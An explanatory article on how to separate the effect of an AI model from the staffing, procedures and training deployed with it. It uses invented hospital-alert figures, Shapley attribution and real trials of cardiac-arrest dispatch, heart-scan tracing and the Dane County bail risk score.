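# Separating the Effect of an AI System from the Effect of the Human Process Around It

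## What gets deployed along with a model

An AI deployment is the introduction of an AI model into an organisation's routine work. For example, a hospital might start scoring its patients for risk, a police force might start matching faces against a photograph database, or an army might start generating lists of possible targets. When organisations add a model, they usually also train staff, write procedures, decide who receives alerts, move people between jobs and tell managers to watch the figures. The *deployment package* is the model together with everything introduced alongside it. The *process* is the human and organisational part of that package: who sees the model's output, what they must do about it, and what time and staff they have to do it.

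When deaths, arrests or mistakes rise or fall after a model's launch, the cause may be the model, the process around it, the two in combination, or something unrelated that happened in the same months. Telling these apart is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA, defines a medical AI intervention as the software plus its "delivery package", meaning the interface and the training. "Deployment package" is a broader term that also covers staffing, procedures and incentives. Outside medicine, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) warn in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* that evaluators attribute outcomes to model performance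 when workflow constraints or incentives may have caused them. One of their examples is a tool that ranks job applicants. It influences recruiters through both its scores and the order in which it lists applications, since a recruiter short of time may never reach the bottom of the list. A rule about how many applications each recruiter must read could therefore change who gets the job even if the scores stayed the same.

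### One alert, from data to outcome

Suppose a hospital installs software that warns staff when patients on its general wards are getting worse. The software's input data are the pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and temperature that nurses measure and type in. When the hospital launches the alert, it may also ask nurses to take these readings more often, and a nurse who visits the bed every two hours instead of every six may notice without the software's help that a patient is getting worse. The data also change for reasons unrelated to the software. Pneumonia is more common in winter, and the *case mix*, the blend of illnesses and severities on the ward, changes when a neighbouring hospital closes a unit.

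The model converts the readings into a score, here a 14% estimated chance that the man will die or need intensive care within a day. The hospital alerts staff at 10%, so an alert fires. Someone at the hospital chose that threshold separately from the trained model and could raise it to 20% tomorrow, after which the same score would produce no alert. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of bedside monitoring studies, describes sites that adjusted their thresholds after launch in response to false alarms and other burdens. Readers of the published evaluation may not learn of such changes. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, many articles on deployed models leave out how the hospital chose the threshold and what training the users had.

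A nurse may miss an alert on her screen if she is standing elsewhere. Hospitals try to make staff more likely to notice alerts through training sessions, "superusers" (colleagues who know the system well) and bedside coaching. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes naming the recipients of each alert in advance, refreshing the model's score at a fixed interval, such as every six hours, and tying alerts to a set response. These are all choices about process, but unplanned changes, such as staff turnover and weariness with false alarms, also affect how much attention an alert gets.

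After reading the alert, the nurse decides whether to call a doctor. The hospital can leave this to her judgement, or it can impose a checklist, a rule that every alert requires a call, or a response-time target that managers review each week. The Korean hospitals in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* all set the alert threshold at 90 and trained ward staff in what the scores meant and how to respond. They did not introduce a mandatory response protocol. A hospital that used the same software but required a call after every alert would have deployed a different package.

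She calls the doctor on duty, who covers four wards and arrives after fifty minutes, or after ten if the hospital added a second night doctor when it launched the software. A flu outbreak among the staff can undo that addition within a week. Whether the treatment then works depends on the man's illness and on slow improvements in surgery and intensive care that were already lowering death rates before the hospital bought the software.

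Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, define symbols for most of this chain for a yes-or-no treatment. The model yields a predicted probability p̂, and the recommendation R equals 1 when p̂ reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the recommendation entered the clinician's decision at all. D is the treatment the clinician intends, A is the treatment the patient receives, and Y is the outcome. M can be 0 for some patients even after the system is installed. A can match R without the model having influenced anyone, because the clinician might have chosen the same treatment unaided. When A and R differ, the clinician may have overruled the recommendation, or may have ordered a treatment that the patient never received. Separate records of M, D and A would show which happened. Routine records typically include A and Y but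 often have no separate entry for D.

The same overall compliance rate can also produce different outcomes, depending on which recommendations clinicians follow. Yang and colleagues imagine two equally large groups of patients, all of whom the model recommends for treatment. Treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in the first group and does nothing in the second. If clinicians follow 90% of recommendations in the first group and 50% in the second, overall compliance is 70%. Swapping the two rates leaves compliance at 70% but raises the overall rate of bad outcomes by four percentage points. The framework doesn't cover everything that gets deployed with a model, because it leaves out system-level changes in workflow, such as a new night doctor.

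### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose that in one year 100 patients at the invented hospital deteriorate in a way that early treatment could reverse. The score crosses the threshold for 80 of them. A nurse reads the alert in time for 60 and calls a doctor for 45, and the doctor arrives in time for 30. Under the old routine, staff would have reached 20 of those patients in time anyway, so the deployment adds only 10 early treatments. If early treatment saves one life in five, the deployment saves two lives that year.

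The figure of 20 is a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened to the same people if one specified thing had been different. Nobody can observe it directly, because each patient lives through only one version of the night. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a standard textbook, begins by distinguishing individual causal effects from average ones. Researchers mostly have to settle for average effects, which they can estimate by comparing groups.

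Any such comparison needs a *comparator*, the alternative against which one judges the deployment. NICE, the body that issues guidance to the health service in England, defines it as the standard intervention, and allows that it may be no intervention. For a ward alert the comparator could be no alert, a simple score that nurses add up by hand, or the same training and night cover without the software. The choice decides the question. Comparing the whole package with the old way of working gives the *package effect*. Holding a stated process fixed and changing only the model's output gives the *model effect*, and changing the process while the model stays present or absent gives the *process effect*. (Dividing the first into the others takes a two-by-two calculation.)

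*Confounding* occurs when the groups differ in something else that affects the outcome. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for sicker patients. That treatment will look worse even if the two are equally good. On the ward, nurses may respond fastest to alerts about patients who already look ill, so patients whose alerts were answered quickly could die more often than those whose alerts were not.

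A related problem with comparing the same hospital before and after the launch is *concurrent change*, which is anything else that changed at about the same time and could affect the outcome, such as season or case mix. Hospitals also tend to buy a warning system after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be more ordinary even without a new system (regression to the mean). *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models* adds that improvements after a launch may reflect other quality-improvement work in the same wards.

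*Randomisation*, the use of chance to decide who gets what, deals with confounding better than any other method. If a coin toss decides which wards receive the alert, the two sets of wards will be alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. But randomisation isolates only the effect of what is assigned by chance. If the chosen wards get the alert, the training and the night doctor together, even a flawless trial estimates the package effect and leaves the model effect unknown. Angus and colleagues call the randomised trial the standard design for causal claims in health care and note that few AI tools have had one.

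### Accuracy and effect

Most published figures about a medical model describe its accuracy, meaning how well its outputs match what later happens. Its effect is the difference it makes to what happens. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports both for a Copenhagen trial of software that analysed emergency calls to estimate the chance that the patient's heart had stopped. Across 169,049 calls, the model identified 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the human dispatchers identified 77.5%. Each call the model flagged as a possible arrest was randomly assigned to show the dispatcher an alert or not. Among these calls, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it.

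The gap of 2.6 percentage points might be luck. A *confidence interval* shows how much luck could have affected the result. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. The Copenhagen counts give an interval from roughly 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better, so the trial is compatible with either no benefit or a worthwhile one. But it rules out assuming that a better detector makes the service correspondingly better. About four in five of the alerts in the intervention group were false, which gave dispatchers some reason to discount them. Blomberg and colleagues suggest finding out whether more training would help, which the trial did not test.

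*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviews 54 randomised trials, 40 of which reported a benefit on their main measure. The gap between accuracy and effect is therefore not universal, but it can be wide. One tool in the review found 4.6 times as many potentially missing diagnoses as standard practice, but clinicians accepted 22.1% of its alerts, and measures of care quality did not improve. The reviewers suspect that alerts added to existing work do worse than outputs built into it, but they acknowledge that they inferred this by comparing different trials, none of which tested it.

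A model can even stay accurate because its deployment does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients, so it reserves treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withholds treatment from the people it would have helped, they die even sooner, and the predictions still look accurate. Conversely, when staff use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, the predicted deaths do not occur and measured accuracy drops. A monitoring team that watched only accuracy would keep the harmful policy and withdraw the helpful one. The proofs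 cover a simplified setting, with a single two-valued patient characteristic and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, but one such case is enough to show that accuracy does not establish benefit. *From algorithms to action* (2022) points out that larger datasets and more flexible algorithms do not solve this problem, because it is causal.

The same limit applies to *shadow mode*, in which a hospital runs a model and logs its outputs without showing them to staff. Because nobody acts on the outputs, shadow mode cannot reveal an effect on patients. It is still a sensible first stage, and *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury* recommends it for checking performance, data delays and thresholds.

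### One bad result, several remedies

The managers of the invented hospital hoped to save more than two lives a year. If a better model caught 90 of the 100 patients instead of 80, and the later proportions stayed the same, a doctor would reach about 34 in time instead of 30. Enough night cover to reach everyone the nurses call about would raise that number from 30 to 45. It would also help patients whom nurses had spotted unaided, so part of its benefit would appear even without the model. With other numbers, the better model could help more than the extra cover, and the death rate alone doesn't show which numbers apply.

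| What the hospital finds | Probable weak link | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores for patients who then deteriorated | Model or input data | Repair the data feed, or replace the model |
| Raised scores just under the alert level | Threshold | Lower it and accept more false alarms |
| Alerts that staff missed or dismissed | Display, training or too many false alarms | Retrain staff, redesign the alert |
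| Prompt calls and late arrivals | Staffing | Add staff or remove other duties |
| Prompt treatment and no better outcomes | The treatment itself | Consider withdrawal |

Staff retraining should be listed separately. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* compares two randomised trials of diagnosis. In one, doctors reasoned no better with an AI assistant than without, although the AI alone outperformed them. In the other, doctors who received targeted training and used the AI at a planned point in their reasoning became markedly more accurate. The trials differ in more than the training, so the contrast only suggests that training helped, but a hospital that had seen only the first result might well have looked for a new model.

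Many hospitals could not fill in the table. Angus and colleagues write that a health system needs enough patients, expertise and infrastructure to tell whether its use of a tool is beneficial, and therefore when to adopt or drop it. They cite Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, who did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

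### Average effects, single events and blame

Finding out whether the alert lowers the death rate takes different evidence from finding out whether a missed alert killed the man in bed 12, because the first question is about an average and the second is about one event. Dawid and Musio call the two "effects of causes" and "causes of effects", and illustrate them with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The claimants had to establish general causation (that Lipitor can cause diabetes) and then specific causation (that it caused theirs). The court found general causation unproven at doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg, and arguable at 80 mg. It found specific causation unproven in both test cases.

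A system's average effect and its role in a single event are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) observes that diet may be a cause of high blood pressure in a population but not in a particular person. A system that halves deaths across a hospital may still cause one by drawing the only doctor to a false alarm. A system with an average effect of zero may have done nothing, or it may have saved ten people and killed ten others. Trials and comparisons between groups address the average effect. For a single death, an investigator reconstructs the night from records and looks for *but-for causes*, factors without which the death would not have happened. There may be several. The man might have lived if the nurse had seen the alert at once, or if the doctor had come within ten minutes.

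Causing harm and being to blame for it are separate. If the nurse missed the alert because she was resuscitating the patient in the next bed, her absence contributed to the death, but she did nothing wrong. The manager who left one doctor covering four wards may deserve criticism even for a month in which nobody died. Blame depends on what people knew, what they could have done and what their job required of them, and courts add rules about duties and standards of proof. In their example of a rail company that wants to screen job applicants with AI, Holmes and colleagues list "Is the tool shifting liability to our frontline workers?" as a question to evaluate separately from productivity and over-reliance. The same concern applies to hospitals, because software can log the second at which a nurse dismissed an alert, while the decision to understaff the night shift may be recorded only in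 the minutes of a budget meeting months earlier.

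## How to divide an effect between the model and the process

Dividing a package effect between the model and the process requires four death rates. Let Y(m,p) be the death rate a hospital would have with the model absent (m = 0) or present (m = 1) and the process old (p = 0) or new (p = 1). Each rate is a *potential outcome*, meaning what would happen to the same patients over the same months under that combination. Suppose the new process consists of nurse training and a second night doctor, both of which could help patients even without the model. The figures below are invented and are given in deaths per 1,000 patients.

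| | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Y(0,0) = 100 | Y(0,1) = 92 |
| Model | Y(1,0) = 97 | Y(1,1) = 80 |

Every effect comes from subtracting one cell from another. The subtractions below run so that a positive number means lives saved.

| Effect | Formula | Lives saved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Package effect | Y(0,0) − Y(1,1) | 20 |
| Model effect, old process | Y(0,0) − Y(1,0) | 3 |
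| Model effect, new process | Y(0,1) − Y(1,1) | 12 |
| Process effect, no model | Y(0,0) − Y(0,1) | 8 |
| Process effect, with model | Y(1,0) − Y(1,1) | 17 |
| Interaction | Y(1,0) + Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) − Y(1,1) | 9 |

So there are two model effects, and we can't say how many lives the model saves without specifying the process. The *interaction* is the part of the package effect that appears only when model and process change together. Here it is 9, which is the difference between the two model effects (12 − 3) and also between the two process effects (17 − 8). *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), an introduction for epidemiologists, splits a joint effect into what each factor does alone plus the interaction, here 20 = 3 + 8 + 9.

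Interaction often arises because one step of the work limits another. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, imagines a software team that can draft 4 pieces of work a day, review 5 and integrate 9. The team finishes 4 a day because drafting is the slowest step. An AI tool that doubles drafting raises output only to 5, because reviewers can handle no more. Raising review capacity to 8 without the tool leaves output at 4, because the team still drafts only 4. Making both changes raises output to 8. Of that gain of 4, the tool alone accounts for 1, the extra review capacity alone for 0, and their interaction for 3.

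It can also arise simply because effects multiply. The tutorial describes a disease that develops in two independent stages, each with a 1% chance. One exposure doubles the chance of the first stage, and another makes the second stage five times as likely. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% or 0.05% with one, and 0.10% with both. The interaction is 0.04 percentage points, even though neither exposure changes what the other does. The effects of an alert that helps nurses notice more patients and a doctor who reaches more of the patients the nurses notice would multiply in the same way. A positive interaction therefore doesn't prove that training made the nurses better at using the software.

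The sign of an interaction can depend on whether one subtracts risks or divides them. In the tutorial's lung cancer data, the risk among non-smokers was 0.67% with asbestos exposure and 0.11% without it. Among smokers, it was 4.5% with exposure and 0.95% without. The difference is far larger among smokers (3.55 percentage points against 0.56), but the ratio is smaller (4.7 against 6.1). The tutorial favours checking differences because they show how many people an intervention would help. Here, removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives. In the hospital example, the choice hardly matters, because adding the two separate effects gives 89 expected deaths and multiplying them gives 89.2, compared with 80 in the cell that has both.

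### Sharing out the interaction

A finance director who wants to credit the 20 lives to two budgets needs two numbers that add up to 20. If the hospital adds the model first, the model gets 3 and the process 17. If it adds the process first, the process gets 8 and the model 12. The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, averages over the possible orders:

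- Model: (3 + 12) / 2 = 7.5
- Process: (8 + 17) / 2 = 12.5

This amounts to giving each part its effect alone plus half the interaction. For any number of parts n, *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) gives the share of part i as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here v(S) is the benefit when only the parts in the set S are in place, and the sum runs over every set that leaves i out. The shares always add up to the total. Because effects measured from one fixed starting point generally do not, *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) offers the Shapley average as an alternative.

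The average gives equal weight to every order, including orders that nobody would follow. It also depends on how the analyst lists the parts. Suppose that training and the second doctor are useless without each other, whether or not the model is there. If the analyst counts them as one process, the model's share is 7.5. If she lists them separately, there are six orders instead of two, and the model's share falls to 6 even though the death rates are the same.

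Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, a simulation of software teams, says that Shapley values "split interaction effects fairly". Fairness here means satisfying conditions that someone chose, such as equal shares for parts that contribute equally. These conditions are sensible for dividing a bonus but less useful for deciding what to buy. A hospital that already employs the second doctor should weigh the software's price against 12 lives, and a hospital that cannot hire one should weigh it against 3, so neither can use the Shapley value of 7.5.

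The same convention appears in work on responsibility for disease. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) considers a lung cancer patient who both smoked and worked with asbestos. Assuming that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, it estimates that smoking was necessary in about 85% of such cases and asbestos in about 79%. These add up to 164% because, for many patients, removing either exposure alone would have prevented the disease. To reach 100%, the paper adopts a rule that splits responsibility equally between the exposures wherever both played an active part. This assigns 51.77% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.57% to asbestos and 2.66% to background risk. The formula is the two-part Shapley value divided by the patient's total risk. The paper states that such rules usually come from the substantive or legal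 context, and courts have used others. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, the UK Supreme Court assigned full responsibility for a cancer to workplace exposure that had raised the risk by about 18%.

The arbitrariness is easier to see in an extreme case. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* borrows an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then works with them to fight a disease. Neither the drug nor the proteins have any effect on the disease alone. The Shapley value would assign half the cure to each, even though removing either one eliminates the whole cure.

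### A model that harms thinly staffed wards

An average over orders can also hide a change of sign. For example, three of the cells could stay at 100, 92 and 80 while the model raises deaths to 104 on wards with the old, thin staffing, because false alarms draw the only doctor away from sicker patients. The model would then add 4 deaths under thin staffing and prevent 12 under full staffing. The interaction would be 16, and the model's Shapley value would be 4 lives saved, although the model doesn't have that effect at either staffing level.

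The package still saves 20, so the managers may not be concerned. But if flu keeps the second doctor at home for a month, deaths rise to 104 per 1,000, worse than before the hospital bought anything. The right response would be to switch the alerts off until she returns. A manager who knew only the package effect, or only the average, would probably leave them on.

The model's average effect in a survey of many wards also depends on how many of them are fully staffed. If a fraction q of wards is fully staffed, and staffing is unrelated to whether a ward has the model, the average effect is −4 + 16q lives per 1,000. When one ward in four is fully staffed, the average is zero, even though the model affects deaths on every ward.

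Alenezi's simulation produces a similar reversal for speed. When AI generates three-quarters of the code changes, the typical time from a programmer's first saved change to release rises from 15.7 to 17.4 hours in a low-capability team and falls from 5.6 to 4.9 hours in a high-capability one. Programmers write faster, so more work arrives for review, and the low-capability team has two reviewers while the high-capability team has four. The teams also differ in testing, release equipment and the size of their changes, and none of the settings for the AI's effects were measured directly. The simulation makes the reversal plausible but doesn't measure how common it is.

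### Which cells a study fills

Most studies observe two of the four cells. The table applies five designs to the original example.

| Design | Cells observed | What it estimates | Cells left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after study of a full launch | Neither (earlier), both (later) | Package effect of 20, mixed with concurrent change | Model only, new process only |
| Two-arm trial, package against old way | Neither, both | Package effect of 20 | Model only, new process only |
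| Two-arm trial, model on or off, new process in both arms | New process only, both | Model effect of 12 | Neither, model only |
| Two-arm trial, old or new process, model in both arms | Model only, both | Process effect of 17 | Neither, new process only |
| Four-arm (*factorial*) trial | All four | Every effect | None |

The original example and the thin-staffing variant both have the values 100 and 80, so a hospital could not learn from a before-and-after study or a randomised trial of the package whether the model alone prevents 3 deaths or causes 4. Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics that introduced an AI assistant along with new ways of working, is a real case with an empty cell.

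Adding the results of separate trials can also mislead. A trial of the model under the new process finds 12 lives saved, and a trial of the process with the model in place finds 17. Both results are correct, but they add up to 29, nine more than the package saved, because each includes the whole interaction. Adding the effects of each part alone gives 11, which is nine too few because it leaves the interaction out.

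The factorial trial can answer all these questions, but it needs a large sample. Suppose a trial randomises 10,000 patients to each cell and the death rates match those in the original example. The 95% confidence interval for the package effect runs from about 12 to 28 lives per 1,000. For the interaction it runs from about −2 to 20, because that estimate carries the chance variation of all four cells. Randomising whole wards would usually widen both intervals. In Alenezi's simulated data, detecting AI's effect on the stability of software releases took about 50 teams, and detecting whether a team's capability altered that effect took about 400. Each added part also doubles the number of cells, so three parts need eight cells and seven need 128.

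Data from ordinary work rarely fill the gap, because organisations seldom change the model and the process independently. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that, in one set of documented business processes, AI is used for less of the work it could do when the steps suited to it are scattered among other steps. We would expect this if workflow and AI interact. But the paper calls the result an association, and says that a causal estimate would need outside variation in how much of the work goes to AI, in how people arrange the work, or in both.

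Researchers who have rates for all four cells should publish them. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for authors, describes a layout that shows separate and joint effects side by side so that readers can judge the interaction by subtraction or by ratio. Readers can also use the four rates to calculate any division of the effect they like, which they can't do from a Shapley share alone.

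### Whether the system can be divided at all

Many safety engineers would refuse to divide an effect between the model and the process. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," writes Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT (quoted in the blog post *System safety engineering*, 2014). *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to AI. On this view, accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how people, machines, incentives and management affect one another. A model's scores for accuracy, fairness or robustness are necessary, but they do not establish safety. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) adds that safeguards such as input filters, output monitoring and incident response may interact to produce behaviour that nobody would see by analysing each alone.

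In an example from Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker aircraft. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. The subsystem's good record in the tanker reflected that aircraft, its crews and their training as much as the subsystem itself.

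Sociologists of technology take the objection further. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a "sociomaterial" tradition that challenges the separation of technologies from the practices of developing and using them. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluators should treat generative AI as a sociotechnical system rather than an isolated predictor, and that prompting and testing a model help constitute the behaviour they measure. On the ward, an alert that a nurse must answer within ten minutes is arguably a different technology from the same words on a screen that she is free to ignore. If so, "the same model under another process" does not refer to anything. The table's two columns would not compare the effects of one fixed object, and the 3 and the 12 would be effects of different things.

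The biologist Richard Lewontin made a related argument about genes and environment in 1974. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can credit each with the number he laid. But if one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would not show who contributed more. By contrast, Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, notes that physicists can properly ask whether gravity or electricity contributes more to a particle's acceleration, because a separate law gives each force. No comparable laws give the separate contributions of an alert and a night doctor.

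Lewontin also rejects the usual alternative of measuring what share of the *variation* in outcomes each cause explains, because that share changes with the mix of cases. For example, in experiments with AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), the choice of model explained 24% of the variation in safety on a recommendation task and 5% on a task about sepsis, so neither figure is a property of the models alone.

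These arguments succeed against shares but not against the contrasts in the table of effects. A hospital can switch the alert screens off and leave the rota, the training and the rules as they are, or it can leave the screens on. The difference in deaths between those two courses of action is well defined whatever one thinks a model really is. The symbols m and p only have to stand for things someone can set, such as whether the screen displays the score (m) and which written protocol and staffing level apply (p). If a ten-minute rule changes what an alert means to nurses, that change is one of the reasons the model effect is 12 under one process and 3 under the other.

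Lewontin's own proposal supports this reply. He wanted biologists to study the *norm of reaction*, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment, and the two-by-two table is a small example of one. The tanker and the MAX can be read the same way, as evidence about closely related subsystems in different surroundings. On this reading, Boeing's error was to assume that a result from one would hold in the other.

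Experiments can also separate a machine's performance from people's attitude to it. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and others in which people repeatedly played a cooperation game with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared when players were told that their partner was a bot. Because the experiment varied the partner's real and reported identities separately, it showed that the bots' skill and the players' attitude to bots both mattered, and that the attitude could cancel the benefit of the skill.

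Part of the objection still holds. A contrast applies only to the processes tested, and many more than two are possible. Staff also adapt, so nurses may gradually stop following a protocol that hasn't changed on paper, and then nobody is using the "new process" that the trial tested. A regulator who approves a model because it saved 12 lives has evidence only for wards with a second doctor. Accident investigators start from one event and may find that no part broke, so they need more than the average contrasts.

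### Combinations that cannot exist

A cell is usually empty because nobody ran that arm, but sometimes the arm is impossible to run. Suppose the new process is only a rule that nurses must call a doctor within ten minutes of each alert. Without the model, there are no alerts for the rule to apply to. Entering 100 for "new process only", because an unused rule changes nothing, would give a process effect of 0 without the model and an interaction of 17. That 0 would follow from how the hospital worded its rule, and no trial could have produced a different result.

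It is more honest to leave the cell out and report the two steps that can happen: 3 lives for adding the model and 17 for then adding the rule. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) describes a version of the Shapley value that keeps only the orders consistent with an assumed causal direction. With two factors, only one order remains, so there is nothing to average and the shares are again 3 and 17. This division is also a convention, because it credits the rule with everything that the model and rule achieve only together, but here it matches the only order in which the hospital could act.

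The hospital may be able to create the missing cell by changing what it compares the model with. If nurses add up a simple score by hand, and the same ten-minute rule applies when the score is high, then m = 0 means "simple score" instead of "no warning", and all four combinations exist. The model effect is then the benefit over the simple score, which may be what a buyer most needs to know. The hospital could also divide the process into parts, since a second night doctor can work without alerts even if a rule about alerts cannot.

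The model-only cell can be trivial for the opposite reason. If nobody can see the scores under the old process, installing the model is the same as running it in shadow mode. Deaths stay at 100 however good the model is, so a model effect of zero under that process is no reason to reject the model.

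## Trials that change only the model's output

To measure the model effect, researchers keep the process the same in both arms of a trial and vary only whether staff see the model's output, or which model's output they see.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, describe these trials with four symbols:

- Z is provision: 1 if the person deciding sees the output, 0 if not.
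- A is the model's recommendation. (Yang and colleagues used A for the treatment received.)
- D is the human decision.
- Y is the outcome.

The model runs on every case, so A exists even where Z is 0. Each case has two potential decisions, D(1) with the output and D(0) without it. The effect on decisions is the average of D(1) − D(0), and the effect on outcomes is the average of Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0)). This notation assumes that the output can affect the outcome only through the decision. A judge who told an arrestee his risk score would break that assumption, because the arrestee might then behave differently.

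Changing a model's output usually affects outcomes less than it affects decisions. If an alert leads doctors to treat 10 more patients in every 100, and treatment saves one in five of them, deaths fall by only 2 per 100 patients. A trial large enough to detect the change in treatment may be far too small to detect the change in deaths.

### A blinded trial of heart scans

A trial at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles measured an effect on decisions about the left ventricular ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Doctors use this number in decisions such as whether to implant a defibrillator. Normally a sonographer, an ultrasound specialist, traces the outline of the chamber, and a cardiologist corrects the tracing and signs off the result. The researchers took 3,495 scans from the summer of 2019 and randomly assigned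 the initial tracing to AI software (1,740 scans) or a sonographer (1,755). Ten cardiologists then finalised the readings in their usual reporting software without knowing whether the AI or a sonographer had made the tracing.

The cardiologists changed the ejection fraction by more than 5 points in 16.8% of the AI's readings and 27.2% of the sonographers', a difference of 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 7.7 to 13.2). The cardiologists took a median of 54 seconds with the AI's tracings and 64 seconds with the sonographers'.

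To hide the source of each tracing, the researchers showed the AI's tracing of only one heartbeat, although the software could trace them all. The cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 32% of scans, guessed wrongly for 24%, and could not tell for the rest. The benefit therefore came from the tracings and depended little on the cardiologists' opinions of AI. But a hospital that buys the software will probably tell its cardiologists that the tracings come from AI, and they may then check them more carefully or less carefully.

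Agreement is also a weak measure of quality, since a cardiologist who accepts a wrong tracing counts as a success. The initial tracing seems to have influenced the cardiologists in both arms. On average, their final readings differed from it by 2.8 points in the AI arm and 3.8 in the sonographer arm, but from the report a cardiologist had written on the same scan in 2019 by 6.3 and 7.2 points. The AI arm was also closer to the 2019 report, which is better evidence because the cardiologist in 2019 had seen neither tracing. The trial could not show whether anyone's health improved, because the patients had been scanned and reported on long before it began.

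### Bail hearings in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, also followed people long enough to measure outcomes. Soon after an arrest there, a court commissioner (the research papers say "judge") decides whether to grant a *signature bond*, which is a promise to return to court, or require cash bail, which is money the person must deposit to be released. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A formula combines these scores with local policy and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

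*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county randomised which hearings received the score. Court staff calculated it for every case but printed it for the hearing only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not see which number was next, so they could not steer a case into either group. In both groups the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lawyers also saw the printout, so the measured effect includes any resulting change in what they argued.

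In 1,891 cases from the first year, commissioners granted signature bonds in 74.8% of hearings without the PSA printout and 74.4% with it. The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues give show that decisions moved towards the PSA's recommendation, whether it was cash bail or a signature bond, and that these opposite shifts nearly cancelled out in the total. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, commissioners required it in 43.3% of hearings without the printout and 51.6% with it. Where it recommended a signature bond, they required cash bail in 14.9% of hearings without the printout and 11.4% with it.

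The final report covers all 30 months of randomisation and two years of follow-up. Among people who scored 5 for new criminal activity, the printout reduced the use of signature bonds from 58% to 45%. Yet 28% of people whose hearings included the score had new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the others. Griffin and colleagues found no significant difference in this rate or in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

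They offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted risk poorly in this county, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under a signature bond but behave under cash bail, or under a larger amount of it.

The second explanation would limit what any model could do. If 13% of a group switch from a signature bond to cash bail, and the switch prevents misconduct by 5% of those people, misconduct falls by about 0.65 percentage points. A trial would need more than 70,000 hearings in each arm for a good chance of detecting that. Even with a perfect score, bail would change the behaviour of only that 5%, so a county in this position should look for a more effective alternative to bail before trying to improve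 the model.

A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would give the score to every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. This ended the comparison group four years before the final report.

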